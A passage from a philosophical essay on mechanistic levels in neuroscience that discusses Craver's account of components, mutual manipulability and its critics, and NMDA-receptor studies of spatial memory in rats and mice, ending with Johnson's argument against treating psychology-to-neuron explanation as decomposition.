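The table also shows only one component at each level, whereas a complete diagram would branch at every row. Other brain regions besides the hippocampus help a rat to navigate. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, for example, also appear in the theory of spatial memory. Long-term potentiation involves much more than the opening of receptors, including the making of new proteins, changes in the structure of the second neuron, and nitric oxide that carries a signal back to the first. Craver remarks that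 thousands of researchers have worked on long-term potentiation for some forty years without fully understanding it.

The activity at the top of the diagram determines which branches belong in it, so the same rat, hippocampus and synapses can be part of different hierarchies. An explanation of how the rat runs through a maze it already knows includes its leg muscles, which would not appear in an account of how it stored the map. The synapses that strengthened during last week's training did so before the run, so their strengthening is a cause of the run and not a component of it.

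### Eric's hair

If levels are to form a descending series, a component of a component should also be a component of the whole. Otherwise someone could explain the rat's map by its synapses, and the synapses by their receptors, even if the receptors had nothing to do with the map. Parts in the ordinary sense do not always meet this condition. In Craver's example, Eric's hair is part of Eric, and Eric is part of a pool team, but his hair is not part of the team.

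Craver solves the problem by asking at each step whether what a thing does contributes to the activity at the top, which here is the team's winning. Eric's shot contributes to the victory, and the contraction of his arm muscles contributes to the shot. The molecules that cross from his nerves to his muscles also contribute, "in some sense". His hair contributes to neither the shot nor the victory, so it is not part of the series.

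Testing each part only against the activity just above it is not enough. Suppose Eric finishes his shot with a flick of the wrist after the ball has gone. Spectators see the flick as part of the shot, and certain forearm muscles contribute to it, but it makes no difference to who wins. If we tested the muscles only against the flick, and the flick only against the shot, both would pass, and we would wrongly count the muscles as components in the victory. We can exclude them by testing them against the victory itself.

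Even with this condition, Craver claims that componency is transitive only "in many contexts". A detail that matters at one level can stop mattering at a higher one. If another molecule would have carried the same signal from nerve to muscle, the victory depended on a signal getting across, but perhaps not on the chemistry of the molecule that carried it.

People consist of cells and cells consist of molecules, so a person who recognises a face has molecular parts. That alone does not show that a description of those molecules belongs in an explanation of how she recognises it. To show that, someone has to trace a series of contributions from the recognition to the molecules, and the series may include some molecules in a cell and leave out others.

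### What is on the same level?

On Craver's definition, two activities can be at the same mechanistic level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. Their size and the kind of thing that performs them don't matter. If two activities don't belong to the same mechanism, such as those of the hippocampus and the kidney's filtering units, Craver sees no sense in asking which is higher. Povich and Craver say the same of hippocampi and horses.

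It is easy to lose sight of this when speaking in general terms. Craver compares three statements:

- This pyramidal cell is at a lower level than this hippocampus.
- Pyramidal cells are at a lower level than hippocampi.
- Cells are at a lower level than organs.

The first claim is true if the cell is a component in something this hippocampus does. The second is too broad, because some pyramidal cells are outside the hippocampus and contribute nothing to it. The third implies that hippocampal cells are at a lower level than a kidney, although they contribute nothing to what any kidney does. Such generalisations are acceptable only as loose summaries of many particular cases.

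Darden noticed that, even within one mechanism, two things can each be on the same level as a third without being on the same level as each other. Suppose that the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus both contribute to a rat's spatial memory, and that neither is part of the other. They are then on the same level. The entorhinal cortex is also on the same level as a synapse in the hippocampus, because neither of those is part of the other. But the synapse and the hippocampus are on different levels, because the synapse is part of the hippocampus.

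Craver accepts the result and concludes that sameness of level has no significance for levels of mechanisms. In a commentary on Craver's paper, Denis Martin wanted a more robust notion of being "at" a level, and Craver replied in *Mechanisms and Emergence*. If Craver is right, we can still count steps, but only along a given route. A protein may be three steps below the rat's learning by one route and five steps below something else the rat does. Lycan's claim that psychological capacities lie several levels above the biology of neurons therefore has no definite meaning until someone picks a capacity and traces a route.

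Given this definition, Craver thinks it is usually a mistake to say that a component causes the activity it belongs to, or that the activity causes what the component does. He follows David Lewis, who held that a cause and its effect must not overlap. Saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the whole. Likewise, the opening of NMDA receptors is part of long-term potentiation, so long-term potentiation cannot cause it.

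The reverse mistake is harder to spot because "long-term potentiation" can also mean the strengthened synapse that the process leaves behind. Suppose an experimenter opens the receptors directly and the synapse becomes stronger. She has caused the end product but not the whole process, which starts with the stimulation of the first neuron, because that neuron was never stimulated. Craver allows that causal language seems more appropriate if the experimenter boosts the receptors' activity during an otherwise normal process, since she then changes how much a given stimulation strengthens the synapse.

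### Six layers and a series of waves

Older accounts of levels would have given Lycan something more like a ladder. In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided everything into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. They assigned each layer to a branch of science, from particle physics at the bottom to the social sciences at the top. Eronen (2015) explains in *Levels of Organization* that they aimed to defend a working hypothesis about how science might become unified. The science of each layer could potentially reduce the science of the layer above, and the list shows which major reductions scientists have yet to achieve.

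Universal layers make a smooth descent easy to define. Scientists would explain each layer by the next one down, using the same six layers for every phenomenon. But the layers fit neuroscience badly. A synapse consists of the end of one neuron, a patch of another and the gap between them, so it is not a cell, part of a single cell or a group of cells. Oppenheim and Putnam's list has no layer for it, although Craver's account of spatial memory has a row for synapses. Povich and Craver also point out that the levels in a star do not correspond to those in a starfish, which has quite different kinds of parts.

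The sciences do not correspond to the layers either. Golgi stained neurons with silver nitrate to reveal their shapes, and Hodgkin measured electrical currents across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre. Both studied cells, but they would have listed different things as the parts of a cell. Conversely, the theory of spatial memory covers many layers, from memory systems to the flow of ions.

The philosopher William Wimsatt kept the idea of levels in nature but made it more flexible. In one diagram, he drew levels as a tree that starts with subatomic particles and branches to stars and galaxies, to societies, and to ecological systems. The tree has to branch because different kinds of wholes have different kinds of parts.

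In another diagram, Wimsatt drew levels as the peaks of a wavy curve. The horizontal axis shows size, and the height of the curve shows how regular and predictable things of that size are. If things behaved equally regularly at every size, the curve would have no peaks, and Wimsatt thought that scientists in such a world might wonder whether they had chosen the right variables. He conjectured that our world has a high peak at the size of single atoms, followed by lower and broader peaks as things get larger.

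The waves do not show what is part of what. Large and small animals are at different points on the size axis, but large animals do not consist of small ones. Lycan's levels are closer to the waves than to the tree in this respect, since he defined a level as a cluster of lawlike generalisations.

Craver regards the waves as an empirical hypothesis that nobody has tested. It is unclear how to measure predictability, since something that is hard for people to predict unaided may be easy to predict with a computer. Many causes and forces also act on things of different sizes. Gravity, for example, acts on both planets and the tiny structures in the inner ear that help people balance. Wimsatt can admit such cases, because he claims only that regularities between things of different sizes are less common.

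Povich and Craver suggest why there might be peaks. In many systems, interactions are much stronger within components than between them, so a scientist who divides the system where interactions are weak will find regularities within the resulting parts. This explains why regularities should cluster around the components of a particular mechanism. But it is harder to see why the components of unrelated mechanisms should be similar in size, as they would have to be if the same peaks occurred throughout nature. Shared building materials might be part of the answer, since very different organs are made of cells.

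### Would anything be lost without levels?

Some philosophers think that if the notion of levels is this limited, we may as well drop it. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, objects that Craver and William Bechtel's account of levels has no plausible criterion for when two things are at the same level.

Eronen also argues that Craver and Bechtel's account of levels is incompatible with what they say about downward causation, in which wholes affect their parts. Craver and Bechtel wanted to allow for the truth in statements such as "learning the maze changed the rat's synapses". They analyse such cases into ordinary causes, which act within a level, and the relation of parts to the whole they make up, which crosses levels. This seems to require a firm sense of "within a level", which their definition of levels doesn't supply. They could rescue the analysis by dropping "within a level"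 and saying that causes hold between things that do not overlap as part and whole. But that would also support Eronen, because the analysis would no longer use the concept of a level.

Potochnik (2022), in *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, would keep the word "level" only for a few narrow uses, such as the levels of a building. She objects that people apply it both to the world and to scientists' ways of studying it, and that it suggests a regular, well-ordered world when much of the world is interconnected and variable. She doesn't think any single concept could replace it. Biology textbooks now usually follow levels of organisation, and she discusses other ways to arrange them that thinking in levels can make easy to overlook.

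More radically, the neuroscience paper *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism* raises the hope that recent experimental methods will do away with the levels picture, and with the long dispute over reduction that philosophers have framed in terms of levels. New methods may well change how researchers trace a molecule's effects on behaviour, but a receptor traced in this way will still be part of a synapse.

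In *Defending Levels* (2022), Craver agrees that people shift between senses of "level" and that this is a real problem, but he calls eliminating levels an over-reaction. He would keep levels of organisation, which scientists use to explain a phenomenon by its parts, and levels of description such as Marr's. He is less sure about what he calls Feynman levels, which are clusters of research on things of a certain size. In *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024) warn that their claims about reduction and emergence apply only to levels of mechanisms, not to size scales or disciplines.

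The title of Craver's 2025 paper in *Synthese*, "Defending levels by trading waves for trees", presumably refers to Wimsatt's two diagrams. Trading waves for trees would mean giving up levels as peaks of regularity at certain sizes and keeping the branching order of wholes and parts. That fits Craver's earlier work with Povich, in which they answer Eronen. They acknowledge that some people will think they have abandoned levels, but describe their account as a "distillate" of the ordinary concept that keeps only what matters for explanation.

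Much of this dispute is about the word "level". By Craver's definition, "the receptor's opening is at a lower level than the synapse's strengthening" means only that the first is a component in the second. Eronen is right that we could always say this instead and lose no information. But his proposed replacements, composition and scale, are not quite sufficient by themselves, because the relation must also include a contribution to the thing we are explaining. Eric's hair is smaller than Eric and helps to compose him, but it has no place in an explanation of the victory.

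Potochnik's objection is more practical, and Craver's own example of the three statements about cells gives it some support. People who start by saying that this cell is at a lower level than this hippocampus soon say that cells are at a lower level than organs, which brings back Oppenheim and Putnam's layers. "Component" is less likely to mislead in this way, because readers will ask what the thing is a component of.

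Another worry is that local levels depend too much on our interests. Machamer and colleagues say that an activity counts as a function when it contributes to something people take to be significant. Even Cummins's throbbing heartbeat would be a component if someone chose to explain the sounds of the body. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective, as Craver thinks, then so do the levels of a mechanism, and he should not call the hierarchy real.

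Levels do seem to depend on which phenomenon a researcher chooses to explain, but this is fairly harmless. She can choose to explain how a rat learns a maze or how it runs through one, but which parts of the rat contribute to each is a matter of fact. The problem is more serious when people disagree about what the phenomenon includes. If it is unclear whether "navigating" includes moving the legs, it is equally unclear whether the leg muscles are components.

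### Smooth descent without a ladder

If levels are only local, we can ask whether the descent from psychology to physics is smooth for a particular capacity, but not for nature as a whole. For maze learning, each step in a smooth descent would go from an activity to the activities of its components, all of which contribute to learning the maze. The steps would continue until they reached activities that take no intelligence and that neuroscientists or chemists already understand. The descent would break if some activity in the series were not made up of the activities of components, or if its components worked in a way that made no difference to the learning.

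The step from one level to the next can be large. Povich and Craver note that some mechanisms have no intermediate levels. In a regular network of simple nodes, there is no level between the whole network and the individual nodes, because the nodes don't form groups whose members interact more strongly with each other than with nodes outside the group. If such a network did something intelligent, an explanation would have to go straight from the intelligent whole to very simple parts, but it wouldn't skip a level. Lycan expected many levels between a psychological capacity and a neuron. That would make each step easier to understand, but continuity in this sense doesn't require it.

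Successfully explaining one capacity through a hierarchy of mechanisms also gives only limited reason to expect that another can be explained that way. Even if neuroscientists completed every branch of the spatial-memory hierarchy, they would not have shown that understanding a sentence involves a similar hierarchy. If levels were instead universal layers, an explanation of cells in terms of molecules would be useful for everything made of cells.

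The conditions for being a lower level are strictest near the top of the hierarchy. Dividing the rat's learning into simpler tasks, such as noticing landmarks and remembering turns, leads to a lower mechanistic level only if parts of the rat carry out those tasks. Dennett's ever more stupid homunculi therefore form a descending series of levels only if parts of the brain do the homunculi's jobs. Craver's hierarchy includes the hippocampus because neuroscientists think that it, and not just the whole rat, forms a map.

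## How can an experiment show that a part belongs to the mechanism?

While a rat learns to find its way around, its NMDA receptors open, its heart beats and its fur gets dirty. On Craver's definition, only activities that contribute to the learning are at a lower level than the learning. Looking at the rat's parts isn't enough to find out which activities contribute, so neuroscientists either interfere with the parts and observe the whole, or change what the whole is doing and observe the parts.

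Philosophers call the relation they are looking for constitutive relevance. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for it called mutual manipulability. According to the test, which Kistler (2025) quotes in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, *X*'s φ-ing is constitutively relevant to *S*'s ψ-ing if:

1. *X* is a part of *S*;
2. some ideal intervention on *X*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing; and
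3. some ideal intervention on *S*'s ψ-ing changes *X*'s φ-ing.

An ideal intervention on one thing affects a second thing only by changing the first. Craver had three kinds of experiment in mind. In an interference experiment, a researcher blocks or damages a part and sees whether the whole still does its job. In a stimulation experiment, she makes the part more active. In an activation experiment, she gets the whole to do its job and measures the part, for example by scanning a volunteer's brain while the volunteer solves problems.

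Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, warn that the results of interference and activation experiments are only prima facie evidence that a part belongs to the mechanism. Damage may remove something that merely keeps the system running, and a part may change during a task without contributing to it. For example, a rat's fur gets wet when it swims, but wet fur doesn't help it learn. Requiring evidence from both kinds of experiment excludes the fur, but it doesn't obviously exclude the heart, which beats faster as the rat swims and without which the rat would learn nothing.

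### Blocking and deleting a receptor

In 1986, Richard Morris and colleagues tested whether rats need NMDA receptors to learn where something is. Oxford University Press's *Experimental Panel 16.2* (2021) describes how they filled a round pool, 2.14 metres across, with water and clouded it with powdered milk to hide a platform 10 centimetres wide just below the surface. Rats could escape by climbing onto the platform, and could learn its position from objects around the pool. Some received AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. After 15 training sessions, the experimenters removed the platform and let each rat swim for 60 seconds.

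A rat searching at random would spend about 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool. The 20 control rats spent about 35 seconds in the quarter where the platform had been, while the 10 treated rats divided their time about equally among the four quarters. High-frequency stimulation produced long-term potentiation in the hippocampus of control rats but not of treated ones.

Rats given AP5 could still learn to choose between two visible platforms with different markings, one of which tipped them back into the water, so the drug had not simply made them blind or weak. In other experiments, AP5 did not affect rats' memory for places they had already learned. Morris (1989), in *Synaptic plasticity and learning*, again found that AP5 impaired spatial learning but not visual discrimination.

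Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, point out that the drug AP5 also reaches the neighbouring neocortex, where NMDA receptors carry much of the ordinary signalling. The drug might have impaired processing there as well as plasticity in the hippocampus. Mice that lack the receptor entirely die soon after birth, so Tsien and colleagues bred mice that lose it only in the pyramidal cells of CA1, one region of the hippocampus.

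The researchers bred mice with two short marker sequences of DNA around part of the gene for a subunit that the receptor needs. They then crossed these mice with others whose CA1 pyramidal cells produce an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between the markers. The enzyme does this in about the third week after birth, roughly two weeks after CA1 has formed, so the deletion probably doesn't disturb the region's early development.

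They compared 11 of these mice with three control groups of 12 or 13 in a water maze, and tested slices of brain tissue separately:

| Measurement | Mice without the receptor in CA1 | Averages of the three control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of CA1 synapses 45 minutes after high-frequency stimulation, as a percentage of earlier strength | 100.4 | 156.9 to 177.7 |
| Time in the correct quarter during the last 60-second test | About 15 seconds, the chance level | 21.4 to 26.5 seconds |
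| Number of times they crossed the platform's former position in that test | 1.64 | 2.8 to 4.2 |

The mutants got faster at finding the platform during training, from an average of 50.3 seconds in the first block of trials to 28.2 in the twelfth, though they remained slower than the controls. But without the platform, they searched the whole pool. They may have learned something simpler, such as the platform's distance from the wall. In an easier task, with a black rectangle marking the platform's location, they eventually did as well as the controls.

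The comparison supports the claim that the receptors in CA1 contribute to place learning, but it doesn't show that they do so through long-term potentiation. Tsien and colleagues call their evidence "still correlational". The mutants also seemed to lack a form of long-term depression, a weakening of synapses that depends on the same receptor. Tsien and colleagues doubt that this explains the deficit, because other mice without long-term depression in CA1 apparently learn places normally.

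McHugh's companion study, *Impaired Hippocampal Representation of Space in CA1-Specific NMDAR1 Knockout Mice* (1996), tested the level between synapses and behaviour by recording from 198 pyramidal-type cells in five of the mutants and 112 in five controls. Cells in the mutants still fired in particular places, but those places were less sharply defined. Pairs of cells that responded to overlapping places no longer fired together. Losing the receptor therefore seems to damage the hippocampal map as well as the mouse's behaviour.

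These studies interfere with a part, but mutual manipulability also requires that changing the whole affects the part. In an example from the Oxford University Press account, rats learned to avoid a dark chamber where they had been shocked. The training changed receptors at hippocampal synapses and strengthened the synapses in some regions, much as high-frequency stimulation does. Stimulation after the training could not strengthen them as much. This is good evidence that learning can change these synapses. But avoiding a chamber is a different capacity from finding a platform, so we can combine the two results only if both kinds of learning use the same mechanism.

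### Mice that know the place but choose the wrong beacon

Bannerman, Bus and colleagues (2012) cast doubt on the water-maze result in *Dissecting Spatial Knowledge from Spatial Choice by Hippocampal NMDA Receptor Deletion*. They deleted the NMDA receptor from the principal cells of the dentate gyrus, another hippocampal region, and of the dorsal part of CA1. These mice learned the standard water maze as well as controls did, but they did worse on a radial maze, where a mouse has to learn which of several arms contain food.

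To find out why, Bannerman and colleagues put two identical beacons in the pool, one at the platform and one as a decoy. The mutants knew where the platform was but were worse at using that knowledge to avoid the decoy. In a follow-up study, *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition* (2014), Taylor, Bus and colleagues started every training trial at an equal distance from the two beacons, and the mutants learned normally. They did worse only in later tests that started close to the decoy.

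Bannerman and colleagues concluded that these receptors are not essential for storing long-term spatial memories. They think the receptors help a mouse choose between responses when its memories conflict. A mouse that cannot stop itself from swimming to the nearest beacon will seem forgetful if the experimenter records only where it swims.

This is hard to reconcile with Tsien's mutants, which had no competing beacon and still searched at random. The two deletions covered different areas, and the receptors that Bannerman's mice kept in the rest of CA1 may have been enough. But Bannerman's mice had also lost receptors in the dentate gyrus, which Tsien's had kept, so neither deletion was simply a larger version of the other.

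Drug studies suggest another way to divide the task. In *A Specific Role of Hippocampal NMDA Receptors and Arc Protein*, rats with blocked hippocampal NMDA receptors could learn a new platform position, at least for a while, in the room where they had trained earlier, but not in an unfamiliar room. The receptors may be needed for learning the layout of a new place, but not for learning where something is within a familiar layout. The review *The search for a hippocampal engram* discusses mice that lacked the receptor in the dentate gyrus and took longer to learn which of two chambers was dangerous. *Hippocampal GluN2A knockdown differentially alters spatial exploration and behavioral performance* (Acutain, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that forming maps, navigating and consolidating memories depend on partly separate mechanisms.

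Mutual manipulability therefore gives a clear answer only once a researcher has said exactly what *S*'s ψ-ing is. "Spatial memory" could mean storing a location, learning a layout or using either one to choose a route. The receptor might contribute to only some of these. If the behavioural test measures several at once, more precise deletions won't show which ones the receptor contributes to.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

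The requirement to intervene on *S*'s ψ-ing raises a more basic problem. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. A change *I* counts as an intervention on *A* with respect to *B* only if it changes *A* and overrides *A*'s other causes. It must also affect *B* only through *A*, if at all, and not be correlated with anything else that affects *B* by another route. For example, a drug that blocks a rat's receptors and also makes the rat too weak to swim would not be an ideal test of what the receptors contribute to finding the platform.

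Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that no change to a whole can meet these conditions with respect to the parts that make it up. Suppose an experimenter changes how a rat learns a maze. The learning cannot change unless at least one of the activities that make it up changes too, so she has also changed a part. Her change affects the part directly rather than through the learning, because the part's activity belongs to the learning, so even with better equipment it would not be an ideal intervention on the learning with respect to that part.

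Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that there may be ideal interventions on parts with respect to wholes. Under their argument, the interference experiments on NMDA receptors therefore still count as evidence, but nobody could satisfy Craver's test as he stated it.

Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objects instead that mutual manipulability is symmetrical but explanation is not. Receptors help to explain learning, but learning does not explain receptors in the same way. Craver can partly answer this by pointing to his first condition, since the receptors are parts of the rat but not vice versa.

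Critics have proposed replacements. Serban and Holm describe one in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. Researchers find that they cannot change the whole without also changing some of its parts, and the best explanation may be that those parts make up the whole. This avoids the impossible intervention, but researchers who have not yet separated two things can't be certain that nobody will.

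Baumgartner, Lorenzo Casini and Beate Krickel suggested in 2020 that researchers look for a change that affects the whole and a part at the same time, and that directly affects at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler objects that this is unrealistic in biology, where many parts work in parallel. AP5, for instance, acts on many receptors at once.

### Looking between the start and the finish

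Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer the objection by no longer intervening on the whole. A mechanism has starting conditions, such as a trained rat's being in the pool, and end conditions, such as its searching the correct quarter. They propose four conditions that are together sufficient for constitutive relevance:

- If an experimenter sets up the starting conditions but inhibits the part's activity, the end conditions change or fail to occur.
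- If she stimulates the part's activity, the end conditions occur.
- If she sets up the starting conditions and the end conditions follow, she also detects the part's activity.
- The activity she inhibits or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity she detects, and within an overlapping range.

Under this proposal, each experiment tests whether an earlier event affects a later one, so researchers do not have to change a whole while keeping its parts fixed. The proposal also makes it harder for the heart to count as part of the mechanism, because making it beat harder would not send an untrained rat to the correct quarter. But opening the rat's NMDA receptors probably would not do so either, since a memory depends on which synapses change. The conditions are only jointly sufficient, so the receptors could fail one and still belong to the mechanism, but the experiments on rats and mice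 would not meet the proposal's standard for showing that they do.

Craver and colleagues conclude that "constitutive relevance is causal betweenness", meaning that a part's activity is constitutively relevant if it lies on the causal path from the mechanism's start to its finish. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this account preserves the spirit of the original test. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes the related criticism that the new account avoids incoherence by reducing constitution to causal mediation.

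Kistler shows what this could do to levels. Suppose a mechanism is the chain

start → *F*₁ → *F*₂ → end,

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the activities of two neurons. Each neuron also has a mechanism, so we can replace *F*₁ with a chain of molecular activities *m*₁ → *m*₂, and *F*₂ with *n*₁ → *n*₂. This gives

start → *m*₁ → *m*₂ → *n*₁ → *n*₂ → end.

If we keep doing this, we end up with a single chain of the smallest activities there are. "Neuron" and "hippocampus" would then only be labels for stretches of that chain. Kistler thinks this would abolish mechanisms at every level but the lowest, and adds that there may not be a lowest level.

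I would put the conclusion less strongly. A long stretch of the chain contains the shorter ones, whether or not anyone labels them.

 But the chain alone doesn't show which stretches belong to one neuron or one brain region, and a theory of levels needs that information.

Kistler's own proposal adds it in two steps. His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a certain sensory neuron belongs to the mechanism, researchers can do three experiments:

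1. They touch the head, record from the neuron a few milliseconds later, and then see whether the worm backs up.
2. They stimulate the neuron without touching the head and watch the worm.
3. They touch the head, inhibit the neuron and watch the worm.

Each experiment reveals only causal relations, though some of these connect variables at different levels. Researchers therefore infer constitution from several experiments, by building a small causal model for each candidate part and combining the models. When a worm retreats from a touch, for example, they infer that a neuron's activity helps constitute the retreat if it lies causally between the touch and the retreat and takes place inside the worm during the process.

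This fits neuroscientists' practice better than a single decisive test does, though Kistler calls it a rough sketch. He requires researchers to manipulate and measure each variable with methods suited to its level. He says a tool for touching the worm's head is at the right level because it is about the same size as the head. But size doesn't determine levels of mechanisms, so he needs another way to decide which methods suit which level.

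### Causation between levels

Craver and Bechtel argue that when people say a whole changed its parts, they are describing ordinary causes combined with constitution, which the two call a "mechanistically mediated effect". In one example, Hal's muscle cells take up more glucose because he has started to play tennis. His playing consists partly of nerve signals to his muscles. These signals make the muscle cells use up their stored energy, which sets off the reactions that take in glucose. The causes and effects are all events within the mechanism, and Hal's playing is not an extra cause acting on his cells from above.

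They treat causation from parts to wholes in the same way. If a general has a heart attack, her heart stops supplying oxygen and her other organs fail. At that point, the organ failure is her death rather than a separate event that causes it.

The analysis explains why experiments seem to reveal causes running both up and down. A change in the parts can be a change in the whole, and that change can then affect other parts. The analysis also avoids a circle in which a whole can't act until a part makes it up, and the part can't make it up until the whole acts on it.

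In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin replies that wholes can cause changes in their parts by constraining them. He relies on Lauren Ross's account, on which a constraint is a cause if intervening on it changes the outcome. Moving a riverbank, for example, changes where the water goes, even though the bank does not make the water flow. Amin's main case is the brain's structural connectome, its network of physical connections. Researchers compared a model of the real network with a randomised one that kept some of its overall statistics. The real network needed less energy to move between patterns of activity, especially to reach rare ones. Amin concludes that the connectome, at a higher level, constrains the mechanisms that constitute it.

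The case shows that the arrangement of connections matters, but it's less clear that a whole is acting on its own parts. Amin says that a constraint is external to the process it limits. If the connectome is external to the changes in brain activity, those changes are not parts of it, and Craver and Bechtel can treat the connectome's influence on them as ordinary causation.

Amin also discusses Woodward's example of a cell membrane, which is a harder case for Craver and Bechtel. The voltage across the whole membrane affects the ion channels that are parts of it, after a very short delay. Craver and Bechtel could answer that the earlier voltage does not include the channels' later opening, so the cause and effect don't overlap. But they would then have to allow that a property of a whole can cause a later change in one of its parts. This makes their claim that causes never cross levels look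 too strong, although it doesn't show that a whole can cause the activities that make it up at that moment.

### From pairs of levels to the whole descent

Even if researchers solved these problems and found good evidence for each step down from maze learning to NMDA receptors, they could not infer that the receptors contribute to the learning. Similarly, Eric's forearm muscles contributed to the flick of his wrist but not to the victory.

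The same can happen when every step makes a real difference. For example, a hypothetical type of receptor might change the strengthening of synapses by at most 10 per cent, in a hippocampus whose map changes only if the strengthening falls by half. Intervening on the receptors can then change the strengthening, and intervening on the strengthening can change the map, but intervening on these receptors alone cannot change the map.

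Researchers therefore have to test directly whether the lowest part affects the capacity at the top, as Tsien and colleagues did when they deleted a receptor in mice and watched them swim. But a direct test doesn't show how the part affects the capacity. Deleting the receptor might affect swimming through the hippocampal map, through the mouse's ability to ignore a decoy, or through both. McHugh's recordings make the map a plausible explanation but don't establish it, since the deletion could have damaged the map and impaired searching separately.

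A stronger experiment would delete the receptor and somehow restore the normal map. If the mice then searched in the right place, the receptor would probably contribute through its effect on the map. If they did not, it would have to contribute at least partly in some other way. An explanation that extends from the capacity down to the receptor needs evidence of this kind at each intermediate level, for the same animals and the same capacity. The water-maze studies come closest to providing it for the receptor and its synapses, where the deletion abolished potentiation in CA1. They are least conclusive about the capacity itself, because researchers still disagree about whether the mice had forgotten the place or had failed to act on what they knew.

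## Is the step from a psychological function to neurons a decomposition?

To find out how an animal stores a location or chooses a route, neuroscientists must at some point move from the task to the animal's cells. Lycan thought of this step as another division into parts, like dividing an organ into cells. Johnson objects that it is a different kind of step.

### A cell and a gene

In Johnson's comparison, atoms, molecules and a cell are different physical things, and the larger ones consist of the smaller. A segment of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information, by contrast, are one physical thing that biologists describe in three ways, so nobody can decompose the carrier into a gene, or the gene into a segment of DNA.

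He thinks that psychology relates to neurobiology as the gene relates to the DNA. His argument has four steps:

1. Psychologists define a capacity, such as understanding language, by what people take in and what they produce. They then propose inner components that could get from one to the other. Neither the capacity nor the components, described in this way, refer to any physical material.
2. Functional analysis divides a capacity into simpler capacities. Taking a physical system apart yields physical parts.
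3. Neither procedure leads from a capacity to a physical part. Someone has to find out which parts carry out the capacity, and that is an identification.
4. There is no "stuff" to a psychological capacity besides neurobiological entities and their activities. It therefore has no place of its own above them in a hierarchy of composition.

According to Johnson, Lycan overlooked this because he put everything on one hierarchy, which requires each item to have both a function and some material of its own. The heart meets this requirement because physiologists have identified what pumps blood with a particular organ, but nobody has found an organ that is the face recogniser.

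The claim about identification is convincing. Dividing "recognise a face" into ever smaller tasks produces only more tasks, however long the division continues. The claim about stuff is weaker. An organism also consists only of its cells and what lies between them, yet Johnson places organisms above cells. To exclude psychological capacities, he must also claim that they are only descriptions, whereas organisms are things.

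### A hierarchy of things and a hierarchy of descriptions

Johnson replaces Lycan's single hierarchy with two. Levels of organisation rank things in nature, and levels of explanation rank descriptions of the same process.

Composition orders the levels of organisation, but composition alone would create a new level whenever two things combined. Johnson therefore adds Wimsatt's requirement that the things at a level interact in regular and predictable ways. His levels are organisms, cells, molecules and atoms. He leaves out the lobes and functional areas of the brain because he thinks only their neurons interact. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski identify levels by important structures instead of interactions, and their list for the brain is longer: systems, maps, local networks, neurons, synapses and molecules.

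Johnson adopts Marr's three levels of explanation. Cognitive psychologists describe what the task is, cognitive scientists describe a procedure that could carry it out, and neurobiologists describe the biological mechanism. Even the description of the task can be controversial. Klaus Scherer holds that an emotional response depends on a cognitive evaluation of what has happened, while Jenefer Robinson thinks that a simpler, non-cognitive appraisal triggers it. Johnson takes them to disagree about what the capacity is, a question that comes before how the brain carries it out.

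The model can be drawn as two vertical lines. The first runs from atoms at the bottom to organisms at the top. The second starts from the first at the level of cells and rises beside it. It represents Marr's descriptions, with neurobiology at the bottom and more abstract descriptions above. The lines meet at cells because the neurobiological description describes some of the interactions among cells. The more abstract descriptions describe those same interactions.

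| Level of organisation | Descriptions of the activities at that level, from the most to the least abstract |
|---|---|
| Organisms | Social psychology, economics and others |
| Cells | Cognitive psychology, cognitive science, neurobiology |
| Molecules | Part of the neurobiological description, in the more detailed version of the model |
| Atoms | None in Johnson's example |

The more detailed version includes molecules because molecular changes make neurons' connections stronger or weaker, which affects how people and animals exercise their capacities.

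In the 2012 published version of his paper, Johnson also applies the model to Craver's account of spatial memory. He turns the description of spatial memory at the top of Craver's hierarchy, with some changes, into the highest level of explanation. He also removes a lower level, because he sees no need for Craver's separate levels for long-term potentiation and the molecular process that carries it out. The remaining molecular description need only cover what is relevant to spatial memory, though it could include other ways in which synapses change. Spatial memory then becomes an abstract description of what cells and molecules do, rather than a whole that has them as parts.

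Johnson's reason for leaving out brain areas is doubtful. If the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex do not interact because only their neurons do, one could equally argue that neurons do not interact because only their molecules do. The omission matters to the larger argument because, without a level between the organism and the cell, a psychologist's subtasks can match nothing in the brain except cells, and a single jump from psychology to neurons looks unavoidable.

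### The same capacity in two relations

Craver treats Marr's levels as levels of realisation, so he would agree with Johnson that they do not rank parts. He also holds that the rat's navigating has components, and these claims can both be true.

The joint activity of the relevant cells, organised as they are, realises the rat's navigation, as the turning of the wheels in a cash register realises its adding. Neither the joint activity nor the navigation is a part of the other, and their relation is close to that between the gene and the DNA. But if the activity of one neuron in the rat's hippocampus contributes to the navigation, that activity is a part of it.

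Johnson's examples focus on the comparison with all the cells, while Lycan's focus on the comparison with some of them. We can't tell from either comparison whether intermediate groups of cells perform the tasks into which psychologists divide navigation, such as noticing landmarks and remembering turns.

### Does identification happen at every step?

Lycan could accept that an identification is needed but deny that this makes psychology special. Physiologists had to identify the pump with the heart, whatever stops the blood flowing back with the valves, and whatever pushes it out with the ventricles. Each identification links a function to a structure, and the parts of the job of pumping correspond to parts of the heart.

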